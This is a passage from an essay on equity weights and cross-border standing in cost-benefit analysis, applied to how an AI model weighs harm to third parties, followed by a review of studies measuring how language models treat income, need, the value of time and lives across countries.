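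Times Higher Education reported that Pearce said the critics had misunderstood the method. He said the figures measured what people in different countries would pay to reduce a risk, not what those people were worth. He also denied that the chapter was an argument for doing nothing about climate change. According to the chapter, weights inversely related to income would make the values of life effectively equal across countries, which is the case where ε and η are both 1.

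Pearce's description of the figures was accurate, but it answers the critics only if someone weights the damage before adding it up. In an unweighted total, a death in India counts for a fraction of a death in the United States, whatever the economists meant by "value". After months of argument, the IPCC changed the summary for policymakers but left the disputed passage in the main text. According to Times Higher Education, the amended summary acknowledged that giving every life the same value would have reversed the authors' conclusion.

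The IPCC's next report, in 2001, recommended one average value for every country. IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* calls this an "equity adjusted" value, cites an estimate of about €1 million, and explains that using the average is formally the same as using income weights with an elasticity of one. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeated the advice, aiming to treat all human beings as equal. A developer who multiplied this €1 million by an equity weight would make the mistake in the last column of the table above.

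### Standing across a border

The fourth person on the street lives in another country. Prest and colleagues distinguish three ways an American analysis can treat that person. The hour of coughing counts as zero if the person has no standing, as 50 cents with full standing and a weight of one, and as $5 with full standing and an equity weight. For the social cost of carbon, moving from no standing to full standing can change the result by a factor of about ten, and then adding equity weights can matter about as much.

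Agarwala and Tol report that during President Trump's first term, the EPA counted only climate damage within the United States, which gave harm abroad no weight. Together with higher discount rates, this cut the official social cost of carbon from $43 to between $3 and $5 a tonne.

The philosopher Peter Singer argued for impartiality in 1972, writing that a person's distance from us makes no moral difference to whether we should help them. In climate policy, Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues (2021) base their model in *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* on the premise that each person's interests count equally. They call their approach "ethically minimal", partly because it leaves out responsibility for past emissions, which many people would include. When they let carbon prices differ between regions, their model leaves rich regions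 with almost no share of future emissions.

Countries also have a selfish reason to count harm to foreigners. Suppose each of ten countries can gain $20 by emitting a tonne of pollution that does $10 of damage in every country, including its own. A country that counts only domestic damage will emit, because its $20 gain exceeds the $10 of damage it does to itself. If all ten do so, each gains $20 and suffers $100 of damage. Assistants that ignored everyone outside their users' countries could produce the same result with any harm that crosses borders.

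On the other side, the political philosopher David Miller holds that compatriots have special duties to each other because a nation is a community whose members share a common life. Robert Goodin holds that everyone matters equally, but that people are better protected if each state looks after its own citizens, much as patients do better when a hospital assigns each of them a doctor. Among economists, Anthoff and Tol point out that governments answer to their own voters. Viscusi recommended in 2023 that American agencies abandon distributional weights and report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones. Reporting both would let readers see what their own country gains while still counting benefits to foreigners.

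Adler and colleagues calculate the cost of carbon impartially. They concede that a globally impartial decision-maker is an "ethical idealization" and that real governments may give less weight to foreigners, but this is a prediction about governments rather than a defence of them.

The arguments for special duties give much stronger support for favouring some people when helping than when causing harm. A parent may buy lunch for their own child before anyone else's, but may not take another child's lunch. Miller's duties to compatriots are in addition to a duty not to violate anyone's basic rights, and a doctor's duty to their own patients doesn't permit them to injure someone else's. The penalty applies to harm that the assistant causes, so these arguments give little support for putting less weight on harm to people in other countries.

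Partiality could be a reason to discount harms to all strangers, including those in the same country, but not to discount distant strangers more. Its defenders could point out that drivers impose small harms on strangers every day, and few people think a parent driving a child to school must give a stranger's cough the same weight as the child's lesson.

A developer who still wanted to favour compatriots should use a separate factor to do so. If harm to foreigners counts for half, the fourth person's hour counts as $2.50, compared with $5 for the poor neighbour. If it counts for a tenth, the hour counts as 50 cents, the same as with full standing and no equity weight. A developer who combined the two factors would see a weight of one and might conclude that the assistant was treating this person neutrally.

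The developer would also have to decide whose compatriots to favour, since an assistant has no country. If the assistant adopts the user's country, the discount falls on the other three people when the user is a firm on the other side of the border. If it adopts the developer's country, an assistant made in California would discount harm to Kenyans even while working for a Kenyan, which none of the arguments for special duties would support.

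## The objection that taxes and transfers should do the redistributing

Many economists agree that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one but still reject equity weights. They want governments to help the poor through taxes and transfers, and everyone else to aim for the largest total net gain, measured in dollars. On this view, a developer who worries about poverty should leave the assistant's penalty for harming third parties unweighted and support better taxes and transfers.

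### How much waste the weights allow

Harberger (1978) objected that weights which differ too much between people can justify very inefficient projects. Harberger's *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2008) gives the example of a project that costs 1,000 and yields benefits of 500. If the people who pay have a weight of 0.5 and the people who benefit have a weight of 1.5, the weighted costs are 500 and the weighted benefits are 750. The project passes, even though half of what it takes from the first group never reaches the second.

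An analyst who uses weights will accept any project whose costs are no more than R times its benefits, where R is the beneficiaries' weight divided by the payers' weight. Up to 1 − 1/R of the costs can therefore be wasted. The table shows this maximum share when the beneficiaries have a tenth of the payers' income, and for two very mild weights that Harberger mentions.

| Weights | R | Largest acceptable waste |
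|---|---|---|
| 1.1 for the poor, 0.9 for the rich | 1.2 | 18% |
| η = 0.7 | 5 | 80% |
| η = 1 | 10 | 90% |
| η = 1.4 | 25 | 96% |
| η = 2 | 100 | 99% |

The shopkeeper's order fits this pattern. Declining it costs the shopkeeper $100 and spares the town $20 of smoke damage, so 80 per cent of what the shopkeeper gives up benefits no one. With a weight of ten on the town, that $20 counts as $200, so the assistant would still decline if the order saved the shopkeeper $199.

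Harberger thinks this leaves supporters of weights without a good option. Weights of 1.1 for a family at the poverty line and 0.9 for a millionaire would do little damage, but few supporters would accept weights so close together, and the weights they would accept imply enormous waste.

A supporter can answer that the poor still gain more wellbeing than the rich lose, even though the project wastes dollars. That is a good answer if the project is the only way to help the poor, but Harberger compares it with giving them money. Suppose collecting and delivering the money uses up a third of it. Taking 750 from the rich would then give the poor 500, the same benefit as the project at three quarters of the cost. A project is worth choosing over the transfer only if it wastes less than a third of its cost.

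The comparison also counts against the shopkeeper's assistant, because at the same rate of loss the shopkeeper could spend $30 to compensate the town in full and keep $70, although this helps the town only if someone sends the money.

Harberger's other objection is that the weights redistribute too little. When economists use similar weights to design an income tax, they often find that the tax rate on an extra dollar should fall as income rises. A higher rate in one bracket discourages work only in that bracket, but it also collects money from everyone in the brackets above. Raising the rate in the lowest bracket therefore brings in the most money while still discouraging work in only one bracket. The economist Richard Layard, replying in *On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980), compared the two objections to Morton's Fork, because Harberger faulted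 weights both for redistributing too much and for redistributing too little.

This second objection matters little here. An assistant doesn't set tax rates, and a tax with falling marginal rates can still take a larger share of income from the rich. In Harberger's illustration, the marginal rate falls from 30 to 22 per cent as income rises, yet someone earning $40,000 pays 15 per cent of their income and someone earning $200,000 pays 21.2 per cent.

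### Why an income tax can do the same for less

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, turned the comparison with cash into a proof. Suppose a government programme costs C and is worth b(z) to each person with income z, for a total of B. The government adopts it and raises everyone's tax by exactly what the programme is worth to them:

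new tax = old tax + b(z).

At every level of income, people are now exactly as well off as they were without the programme, so nobody has a reason to work more or less than before. The government has collected B and spent C, which leaves B − C to hand out in whatever way it thinks fair. A programme with a larger B − C leaves more to hand out, even if most of its benefits went to the rich. Even a government that cares a great deal about the poor should therefore choose programmes by their unweighted net benefits.

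*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) made the same argument about legal rules. In its example, an efficient rule for accidents leaves each person with an expected cost of $1,000, including precautions and damages. Under a redistributive rule, rich people pay more when they injure someone and poor people pay less. The expected cost then ranges from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone on $100,000. If incomes are spread evenly between those levels, the average is $1,250, because the rich now take too much care and the poor too little.

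The government could instead keep the efficient rule and adjust the income tax so that each person's tax and accident costs add up to the same total as under the redistributive rule. Everyone would be as well off and work as much, and the government would have an extra $250 per person to give back.

The redistributive rule discourages work, as income taxes do, so this drawback of taxes is no reason to prefer the rule. Under the rule, each extra dollar of income raises a person's expected accident costs by 1.5 cents, which reduces the incentive to work as much as a 1.5 per cent income tax would. The rule also distorts how careful people are, which the tax does not.

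In Kaplow and Shavell's yacht example, a law that demands excessive care from yacht owners distorts behavior in three ways. It wastes effort on precautions, discourages people from yachting and slightly discourages high earners from working. A special tax on yachts avoids the wasted precautions, and an income tax also avoids discouraging people from yachting.

We can apply the argument to the assistant if the shopkeeper and the townspeople pay taxes to the same government. The assistant places the order, and the government takes $60 more from people like the shopkeeper and gives it to people like the townspeople. The shopkeeper ends up $40 ahead, and so does the town after bearing $20 of smoke. Both do better than if the assistant had declined.

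### What the proof needs

Hylland and Zeckhauser prove their result for a society that makes "one grand decision" about taxes and programmes together. They acknowledge that real governments decide things one at a time, and that if the two kinds of decision were completely independent, a group with distributional goals should pursue them in both. The orders an assistant places are about as independent of tax policy as a decision can be, because no finance ministry will change its rates when a shopkeeper buys from a dirtier supplier.

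The proof also assumes a fixed population with no migration, a government that observes everyone's income perfectly, and people who choose their own working hours and have the same tastes. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, derive a more general result for people who differ in what they like to consume as well as in what they can earn, but it still requires conditions on how their tastes differ.

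The objection also depends on everyone with the same income getting the same benefit. But smoke can drift over one poor town and miss another. An income tax treats the two towns alike, so the government can use it to compensate poor people on average but not the particular people who breathed the smoke.

How much this exception matters depends on the size of the harm. Suppose half the people on $5,000 lose $1,000 each, and the government gives everyone in the group $500 to cover the average loss. Half end up $500 ahead and half $500 behind. With η at 1, this unevenness is as bad as each person losing about $25 for certain. Among people on $50,000, the same gains and losses would be as bad as each losing $2.50. So even with ideal taxes, an uneven harm does less damage when it falls on the rich. If the harm is one cent instead of $1,000, the unevenness is as bad as losing less than a millionth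 of a cent. The exception therefore supports extra protection against evictions and lost jobs, but hardly any against a single whiff of smoke. If small harms kept falling on the same town, they would eventually add up to enough for the exception to matter again.

Oddly, the same reasoning can favour a programme that mainly helps the rich over an equally valuable one that mainly helps the poor. Hylland and Zeckhauser imagine two such programmes, each of which reaches a random half of every income group. If taxes adjusted for the average effect, they would choose the programme for the rich, because the risk of missing out would then fall mainly on people who can bear it more easily.

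### Leaving the job to specialists

The legal scholar David Weisbach reaches a similar conclusion from how organisations work. He argues that each agency should stick to the task it is good at. An environmental agency knows about pollution but sees only a small part of what a government does. If it favours the poor in its own rules, it may duplicate or undo what the tax and housing authorities are already doing. A tax authority has records of everyone's income and can change one tax schedule for the whole country.

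An assistant seems even less suited to redistribution than an environmental agency, because it sees one order at a time and usually has to guess people's incomes. Kaplow and Shavell point out that courts can redistribute only between people who end up in a lawsuit, and that a rule favouring plaintiffs backfires when the plaintiff is richer. An assistant's help would be similarly haphazard, since it could reach only those poor people who happen to live near a user's supplier.

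Taxes and transfers are still more efficient when assistants make millions of these choices. If assistants declined a million orders like the shopkeeper's, users would lose $100 million and poor towns would avoid $20 million of harm. A tax authority that lost a third of the money along the way could deliver $20 million to those towns by raising $30 million.

Weisbach's worry about coordination is less serious for an assistant. An agency with a target for how much to redistribute has to know what other agencies have done. An assistant with an equity weight needs only the person's present income, which already reflects what the government has done, provided the developer uses income after taxes and benefits. Equitable Growth recommends this measure because weights based on income before taxes and benefits exaggerate how badly off poor households are. If new benefits raise someone's income from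 $5,000 to $10,000, their weight at an η of 1 falls from ten to five without any coordination.

A developer can also apply one formula to every order, while officials in fifty agencies might each improvise. But a mistake in the formula recurs in every order instead of averaging out.

Leaving a job to a specialist makes sense only if a specialist is doing it. A clerk can reasonably leave a fire to the fire brigade, but not when everyone knows there isn't one.

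### When nobody sends the money

Supporters of weights have long replied that the compensating transfers often don't happen. Kaplow and Shavell decline to settle what courts should do when a legislature redistributes too little. They doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing. Legislators could, however, easily overlook harms of one cent for years.

Liscow argues in *Democratic Law and Economics* that citizens' beliefs about what people deserve shape tax policy, so legal rules should typically do some redistributing. A voter might oppose a higher income tax because they think people deserve what they earn, without believing that a firm deserves to save money by sending smoke over a town. Taxes would then stay too low to compensate the town, even if voters sympathised with it.

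Hemel (2025) argues that an analyst should either ignore both the costs and the benefits of redistribution, as traditional cost-benefit analysis does, or count both. Hemel thinks the choice between these standards depends on political conditions, such as whether voters can hold the decision-maker to account. A developer who adds equity weights but ignores their effects on people's incentives would be counting only the benefits. The omission is harmless when the harm is a few cents' worth of smoke, because nobody will turn down a raise to keep a higher weight. It would be more serious if assistants routinely denied high-income users large savings.

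Some decisions are part of the transfer system. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* points out that the US Congress often asks agencies to decide who qualifies for housing, food or medical assistance, and that the usual reason for ignoring distribution doesn't apply to those rules. An assistant that helps a housing office allocate flats would be working within the benefit system, so it couldn't ignore the poor on the grounds that the system will help them.

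The reply is strongest when the harm crosses a border. A user in Ohio and a farmer in Kenya share no tax authority, so no one could adjust a tax schedule to redistribute between them. Lang cites earlier theoretical work showing that a single global carbon price is best only if we ignore distribution or if countries can make unlimited lump-sum payments to each other.

A parallel dispute concerns whether to prevent climate damage to future generations or invest the money so that they can pay for it. If spending $10 trillion today would prevent $100 trillion of damage in a hundred years, investing it seems better, because at 3 per cent interest it would grow to more than $190 trillion. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future*, reject this argument because no market can carry resources securely across centuries. Relying on taxes and transfers has a similar problem when no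 government can levy the tax, since in both cases the people harmed are never compensated.

A developer could try to create the missing transfer. Sending a cent to each of 2,000 strangers after every order would be impractical, but after a thousand orders each would be due $10, and one payment a year might be feasible. If 80 per cent of the money arrived, the user would pay $25 per order, the town would get its $20 and the user would keep $75. That is much better for the user than a refusal and no worse for the town. This would work for a town the developer can identify and pay, but not for carbon dioxide, which harms billions of people over centuries.

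### Harming people and not helping them

Kaplow and Shavell's argument is about the overall distribution of income, not what particular people deserve to receive. This matters because a penalty for harm concerns what an assistant does to people, while a tax system also concerns what people should have regardless of who harmed them. For example, someone who breaks a poor neighbour's window can't refuse to pay for it by saying that the government should do more about poverty.

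A person who breaks a neighbour's window owes the neighbour one window, whether the neighbour is rich or poor. The difference between harming and failing to help is a good reason to penalize harm to outsiders, and perhaps to multiply all such harm by three, but it doesn't by itself justify a larger multiplier for harm to the poor.

The moral argument supports an equity weight only if we add that a wrong is more serious when it sets the victim back further, which is plausible. Taking $20 from someone who needs it for food is worse than taking $20 from a millionaire if neither gets it back, but most of the difference disappears if both get it back promptly. So the argument supports equity weights mainly for harms that nobody compensates.

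Equity weighting also helps with losses that rise with income. Kaplow and Shavell note that efficient damages for lost earnings are higher for victims who earn more. Without the weight, an assistant that caused two people to each miss a week's work would record about $1,000 of harm to the one earning $50,000 a year and $100 to the one earning $5,000. With η at 1, the two weeks count equally, which fits the idea that the assistant has wronged both people to the same degree.

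### Weights taken from the tax system

Hendren (2014) takes a middle position in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, weighting each person's gains and losses by what it costs the government to make people with that income $1 better off through the tax system. If taxes had no effect on behaviour, the cost would be $1 for everybody, and all the weights would equal one. In practice, people respond to taxes in ways that change how much the government collects, so the cost can differ from $1.

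Hendren estimated these costs from all American income tax returns for 2012 and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes. When the government cuts tax rates for the highest earners, they report more income, and the tax on it recovers part of the cost, so a $1 benefit to them costs about $0.65. A $1 benefit to the lowest earners costs about $1.15, because people adjust their earnings to get more of a tax credit for low-paid workers. At an income of around $43,000, a $1 benefit costs $1, so the weight is one.

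A poor person's dollar thus counts about 1.77 times as much as a rich person's (1.15 divided by 0.65). In other words, when the government makes the richest people $1 worse off, it can make the poorest about 57 cents better off, and the other 43 cents are lost.

This ratio is small compared with those between weights that measure what a dollar is worth to its recipient. Acland's report for Equitable Growth, using an η of 1.6, gives a weight of about 2.5 to households at the 25th percentile of American incomes and about 0.5 to those at the 75th. The ratio is about five, even though neither group is very poor or very rich. With an η of 1, two people's weights would be in the same ratio as Hendren's extremes if one earned 1.77 times as much as the other.

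One kind of weight measures how much help is worth to a poor person, while Hendren's measures the most anyone should give up to provide it when the tax system offers another way to help. A starving person may value a loaf of bread at $100, but nobody should spend $50 to get them one while a shop next door sells it for $2. Hendren's weight corresponds to the shop's price, and an assistant can use it to judge how much others should give up for a poor person's benefit.

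Suppose the shopkeeper is one of the richest Americans and the townspeople are among the poorest. Under Hendren's weights, the $100 benefit counts as $65 and the $20 harm as $23, so the assistant places the order. It would decline only if the harm were more than about $57. Hardly anyone would work less because of a refusal, but the shopkeeper would lose $100 to spare the townspeople $20, which wastes 80 per cent of the money. Redistributing through the tax system wastes about 43 per cent.

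Hendren presents his method as a corrected version of the Kaldor-Hicks test. If the weighted total is positive, the government can combine the change with a tax adjustment that leaves everyone better off. He acknowledges that this reasoning arguably applies only if the government actually makes the adjustment. Without it, the town still has the smoke, and a weight of 1.15 doesn't measure how bad that is for people on $5,000.

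His weights would also make today's American tax schedule the best possible one. Someone who believes that a poor person's dollar should count ten times as much as a rich person's must therefore think that the rich pay too little tax. If raising that tax is a real possibility, doing so would help the poor much more per dollar than a project that wastes 90 per cent.

### Whether the poor would rather have cash

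An equity weight can hide the townspeople's preference for money over cleaner air. If declining the order gives them a $20 benefit, a weight of ten counts it as $200, although they would prefer $25 in cash.

Harberger gives evidence that people often prefer cash to help in another form. The Indian government provided some of its low-paid employees with good housing, with 20 square metres per person. Many families took in tenants until each person had 10 square metres again, apparently because they wanted the rent more than the space. Some Americans sell their food stamps illegally for the same reason.

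The objection holds only if someone actually offers to pay the people harmed. Before refusing an order, an assistant should therefore check whether the user could compensate them and still be better off.

Harberger's alternative to equity weights is to value what the rest of society wants for the poor. In a case he worked on in the Philippines, the concern was how much projects helped children in poor families stay in school. A project that raised children's schooling from the level typical of the poorest tenth of families to that of the next tenth received a credit of 50 per cent of the extra cost of that schooling. The credit was 40 per cent for the next step up, fell to 10 per cent for the step from the fifth tenth to the sixth, and was zero after that. Similar credits could apply to housing, nutrition and health care.

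He acknowledges that this approach is paternalistic, since it counts taxpayers' wishes and not the families'. That is defensible when taxpayers are giving something away, but it is a poor model for a penalty, because the people who live with the smoke have more right than anyone else to say how bad it is.

### Poorer people who gain

A penalty for harm leaves out benefits to third parties. Suppose a user has an income of $50,000, and an assistant can save them $60 by booking a room in someone's home instead of a hotel. The host charges $90. Cleaning, electricity and the least the host would accept for the trouble come to $75, so the host gains $15. The guest also adds $10 to the water and cleaning bills the neighbours share. The next table compares a building where the host and neighbours earn $50,000 with one where they earn $5,000, using an η of 1 and a reference income of $50,000.

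| | Everyone in the building on $50,000 | Everyone in the building on $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| User's saving | $60 | $60 |
| Weighted harm to neighbours | $10 | $100 |
| Score counting only harm | $50 | −$40 |
| Weighted gain to host | $15 | $150 |
| Score counting the gain too | $65 | $110 |

Counting the host's gain reverses the decision in the poorer building. An assistant that weights only harms books the room from the richer host but refuses the identical room from the poorer one. If many assistants did this, a rule intended to protect the poor would reduce poor hosts' business.

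The developer has to count only what remains of the host's $90 after costs and trouble. Counting the whole $90 would add $900 to the score and make almost any harm to the neighbours look acceptable. Harberger explains the principle with wages. When pay rises from $10 an hour to $11, a worker who would have taken the job for $10.50 gains only 50 cents an hour by taking it. The host's gain must be at least $4 for the booking to go ahead. If another guest would have taken the room at the same price, the gain is zero and the assistant should decline after all. The assistant should also subtract anything the hotel's cleaners lose.

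How much a worker gains from a job depends on their alternatives. Harberger imagines a shipyard that employs 1,000 people at government wages. In Santos, a port in the richest part of Brazil, the workers might earn as much elsewhere. In Fortaleza, in the poor northeast, the same wages could lift them from the poorest tenth of the population to the third-poorest tenth. An assistant choosing between suppliers would rarely know this much about their workers. Harberger adds that even a correct measure of workers' gains gives little credit for new jobs, because people who were barely willing to take them count as gaining almost nothing, even though their children may eat better and stay in school longer.

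### Harms at home and abroad

The case for leaving redistribution to taxes is strongest for small harms within one rich country. The user and the people harmed share a government, which knows most people's incomes and already runs large benefit programmes. For harms such as higher electricity bills or faint smoke, a developer there could reasonably use weights no further apart than Hendren's. Larger weights are easier to defend for evictions and other heavy losses, because a government can't use an income tax to identify the particular people who suffered them. They are also easier to defend in countries where most people work informally, because the government can't adjust taxes to incomes it can't see.

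The arguments of Kaplow and Shavell and of Weisbach depend mainly on a tax and transfer system that covers both parties, and Hendren derives his weights from a tax schedule. Neither exists across a border. Harberger's point about waste still applies where someone can pay the victims, and an assistant should then arrange the payment before it considers refusing. For most harms abroad, no such payment is available, and none of these objections is a reason to keep the weights close to one.

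The objection about poorer people who gain applies in both settings, but leaving out their gains distorts the score more abroad because the weights are larger. If the reference income is American output per head and η is 1, the average person in sub-Saharan Africa has a weight of about 18. Leaving out a $5 gain to a seller there then distorts the score as much as leaving out about $90 of an average American user's savings.

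## How language models already treat income and need

An assistant built without equity weights can still treat rich and poor people differently because of tendencies its language model acquired in training. Several experiments have measured these tendencies.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), the study that deals most directly with need, gave language models the role of a university professor. Two people of the same academic rank email the professor to ask for the same item (a paywalled paper, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV), and the model has to choose which one of them gets it. One requester comes from one of 32 countries in the Global North and the other from one of 80 in the Global South, a loose label for mostly poorer countries that here also covers Qatar and Singapore. AlDahoul and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, for a total of 307,200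 prompts across five models.

Three large commercial models usually chose the Southern requester. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 87 per cent of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 75 per cent. Two small models did the opposite. Llama 3.1 8B chose the Southern requester 30 per cent of the time and Gemma 3n 15 per cent.

For the large models, the main reason seems to be income. The odds of selection (the chance of being chosen divided by the chance of not being chosen) were nine to ten times lower for a Southern country ten times richer than another. If a model picks a requester from a very poor country over a Northern rival 90 per cent of the time, it would pick one from a country ten times richer over the same rival only about half the time.

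The Southern label alone did little to help a requester. When both countries had the same income, the estimated chance of choosing the Southern requester was 60 per cent for Gemini (a weak preference), 48 per cent for Claude (no preference) and 35 per cent for GPT-4o (a preference for the other requester). For the small models it was 11 to 13 per cent, and income had little effect on their choices. AlDahoul and colleagues point out that these small models can run on a laptop or phone, which makes them natural candidates for a private email assistant.

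Factors other than need also influenced the models. In a second experiment they chose between four people from the same country and hardly ever picked the undergraduate, although students usually have less money than professors. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of its decisions. The order of the names also mattered. Claude typically chose the Southern requester 74 per cent of the time when the Northern one came first and 92 per cent when the Southern one did. Reversing the order changed the odds about as much as a fourfold difference in income.

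### Why the odds are not a welfare weight

The regression behind these results estimates how the logarithm of the odds changes when a Southern country's income rises tenfold. The change is −2.19 for GPT-4o and Claude and −2.34 for Gemini. A change of −2.30 would divide the odds by exactly ten, so the odds fall almost exactly in inverse proportion to income:

odds of selection ∝ income^(−2.19/2.30) = income^(−0.95)

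The exponent for Gemini is −1.02, close to the −1 of an equity weight with η at 1, which is inversely proportional to income. These models may therefore already use an η of about 1, though the similarity alone doesn't establish this.

But the odds measure how regularly a model picks the poorer person when both people would gain the same amount, while an equity weight measures how much a richer person would have to gain to outweigh a given gain to a poorer one. A model that counts a poor person's dollar as $1.01 and always chooses the larger total would pick the poorer person every time it faced two identical requests. Its odds would therefore be infinite, even though its weight is only 1.01.

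The odds would equal the weights if a model chose in proportion to value, picking something worth ten times as much ten times as often, but the experiment doesn't show that models do this. If only the ratio between the two incomes mattered, making the Northern country ten times richer should also have multiplied the Southern requester's odds by nine or ten. It multiplied them by about four for Gemini, six for GPT-4o and seven for Claude, although the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude are too uncertain to rule out equal effects for the two incomes.

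To measure a weight, an experimenter would need to make the requesters' gains unequal. For example, the paper might save the richer requester a month of work and the poorer one a week. The experimenter could then vary the gains to find the point at which the model switches from one requester to the other. The experimenter would also need personal incomes, since Ethiopia's output per head is a poor estimate of what an Ethiopian professor earns.

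AlDahoul and colleagues accept that choosing the poorer requester can be a defensible way to break a tie. An assistant deciding whether to place an order rarely has a tie to break. Its position is closer to their pilot study, in which the professor received a single request instead of competing ones. Every model in the pilot approved every request, regardless of country.

The models often cite limited resources and barriers to access, but their explanations don't establish what drives the choice. The prompt told the models to analyse both requesters before choosing, but the answer format put the decision before the analysis, so the explanation may be a rationalisation. Claude refused to choose in 3.3 per cent of its responses, typically on the grounds that deciding by nationality alone would be discriminatory. In nearly all the others, it decided by nationality alone.

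### The price of an hour

Models look less generous when asked for a price. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told five models to act as an assistant that makes decisions for its user. The user has arrived at a prepaid appointment and can get a partial refund by waiting an hour. The researchers varied the user's country across 193 options and the refund from $1 to $25, then estimated the refund at which each model switched from refusing the offer to accepting it.

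| Model | Average for Africa | Average for Europe | Variation between countries that mean income explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |

All five models put a higher price on an hour in Europe than on one in Africa. The last column measures how closely the prices follow income, not how steeply they rise with it. For GLM and DeepSeek, prices follow income closely, and they still did when He and colleagues reworded the prompt. For the other three, the relationship is loose and changed with the wording. Under one wording, Mistral's price was $25 in every country, and Claude Haiku's was $25 in most. The prices might also have differed more without the limits of $1 and $25.

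An assistant that used GLM's prices to estimate harm would have the same bias as willingness to pay. Delaying ten strangers for an hour would count as $63 of harm in Europe and $11 in Africa, so the assistant would choose to delay the Africans. An equity weight of nearly six on the African delay would make the two count equally.

In the experiment, though, the person waiting is the assistant's own user, and a low price isn't obviously bad for them. Someone on a low income may be glad to earn $2 by sitting in a waiting room, and an assistant that refused the offer on principle wouldn't be helping them. The risk is that businesses learn what assistants will accept and stop offering more than $2 in poor countries. He et al. take no position on whether equal or unequal prices are fairer.

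A model could correct for low prices only if it could estimate fairly well how much money matters to poorer people. The evidence on this is mixed. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that six models predicted a somewhat stronger link between income and life satisfaction than survey data show. But *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that four models predicted about the same link in more and less developed countries, although the real link is stronger in less developed ones. Models may therefore overstate the link in general and still miss how much stronger it is in poor countries.

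### Exchange rates between lives

An early result from February 2025 seemed to show a much more troubling kind of unequal treatment in GPT-4o. Researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and fitted a score to each outcome. They then used the scores to calculate how many lives in one country were equivalent to one life in another, based on the model's choices. One Japanese life came out equivalent to roughly ten American lives. American lives also scored below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives.

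The United States, China and Pakistan are ordered from rich to poor, which resembles the professor's choices. Japan is also rich but doesn't fit the pattern, so income can't be the whole explanation.

The tenfold figure also depends on the researchers' assumption that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that going from one life to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. If a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, the curve is nearly flat, and even a slight preference between countries produces a huge exchange rate. A ratio of ten may therefore reflect low sensitivity to the number of lives as much as a strong preference for Japanese people. In either case, a developer who wants every life to count equally would have to correct for the ratio.

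Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such rates change with the task a model is doing. They didn't include GPT-4o, so their results neither confirm nor refute the figure for Japan. They asked five other models to compare 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money and animals saved. The models made each comparison in five settings: with no stated task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

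The exchange rates between outcomes changed a lot from one setting to another, although the broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged across the models, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Rewording a question or changing the randomness of the model's output had much smaller effects in the part of the study where Trhlik and colleagues compared them.

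A shift by a factor of 2.47 is large for an equity weight. For someone with a tenth of the reference income, it is the difference between a weight of 5 and one of about 12, which corresponds to an η of 0.7 versus 1.1. Economists have argued for decades over a range not much wider than that, and a model may shift this much when asked for a Reddit post instead of a news article.

The finding also raises a doubt about the professor experiment, which used only one prompt for each kind of request. When Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare countries on matters such as culture and "vibes", all five leaned further towards the Global South when writing a video script and further towards the North when they had no stated task. Those comparisons don't concern need, but the shift makes it plausible that the professor's choices would also change in another setting.

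### Equal shares, efficient shares and medical need

The studies described so far attach a country to each person. Others leave income out and test whether models favor equality at all. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models a set of division problems that people had answered in an earlier experiment and asked for the fairest allocation.

One problem has three people, three goods and five units of money. The table shows what each good is worth to each person.

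| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets good 1, B gets good 2 and the money, and C gets good 3, each ends up with exactly 45, for a total of 135. Giving both good 1 and good 3 to C would raise the total to 140, but C would have 95 and A at most the five units of money. Among the human participants, 55.1 per cent proposed the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. In another problem, without money, 32.6 per cent of people chose the perfectly equal division, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and none of the other models' answers.

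Across all the problems, the models tended to favour allocations that were efficient or in which nobody would rather have another person's share. This may partly reflect a lack of skill at finding equal divisions. The models' explanations often describe giving goods one at a time to whoever values them most, a shortcut that rarely leads to an equal division. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of allocations instead, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. These two models' failure to produce equal divisions themselves therefore isn't good evidence that they don't favour them. Gemini and Llama almost never chose the equal allocation, even from the menu.

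Newer models also produced unequal results in a longer test. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out work to a group of 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The equality score ran from 0, where one recipient gets all the work, to 1, where everyone gets the same amount. The 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82.

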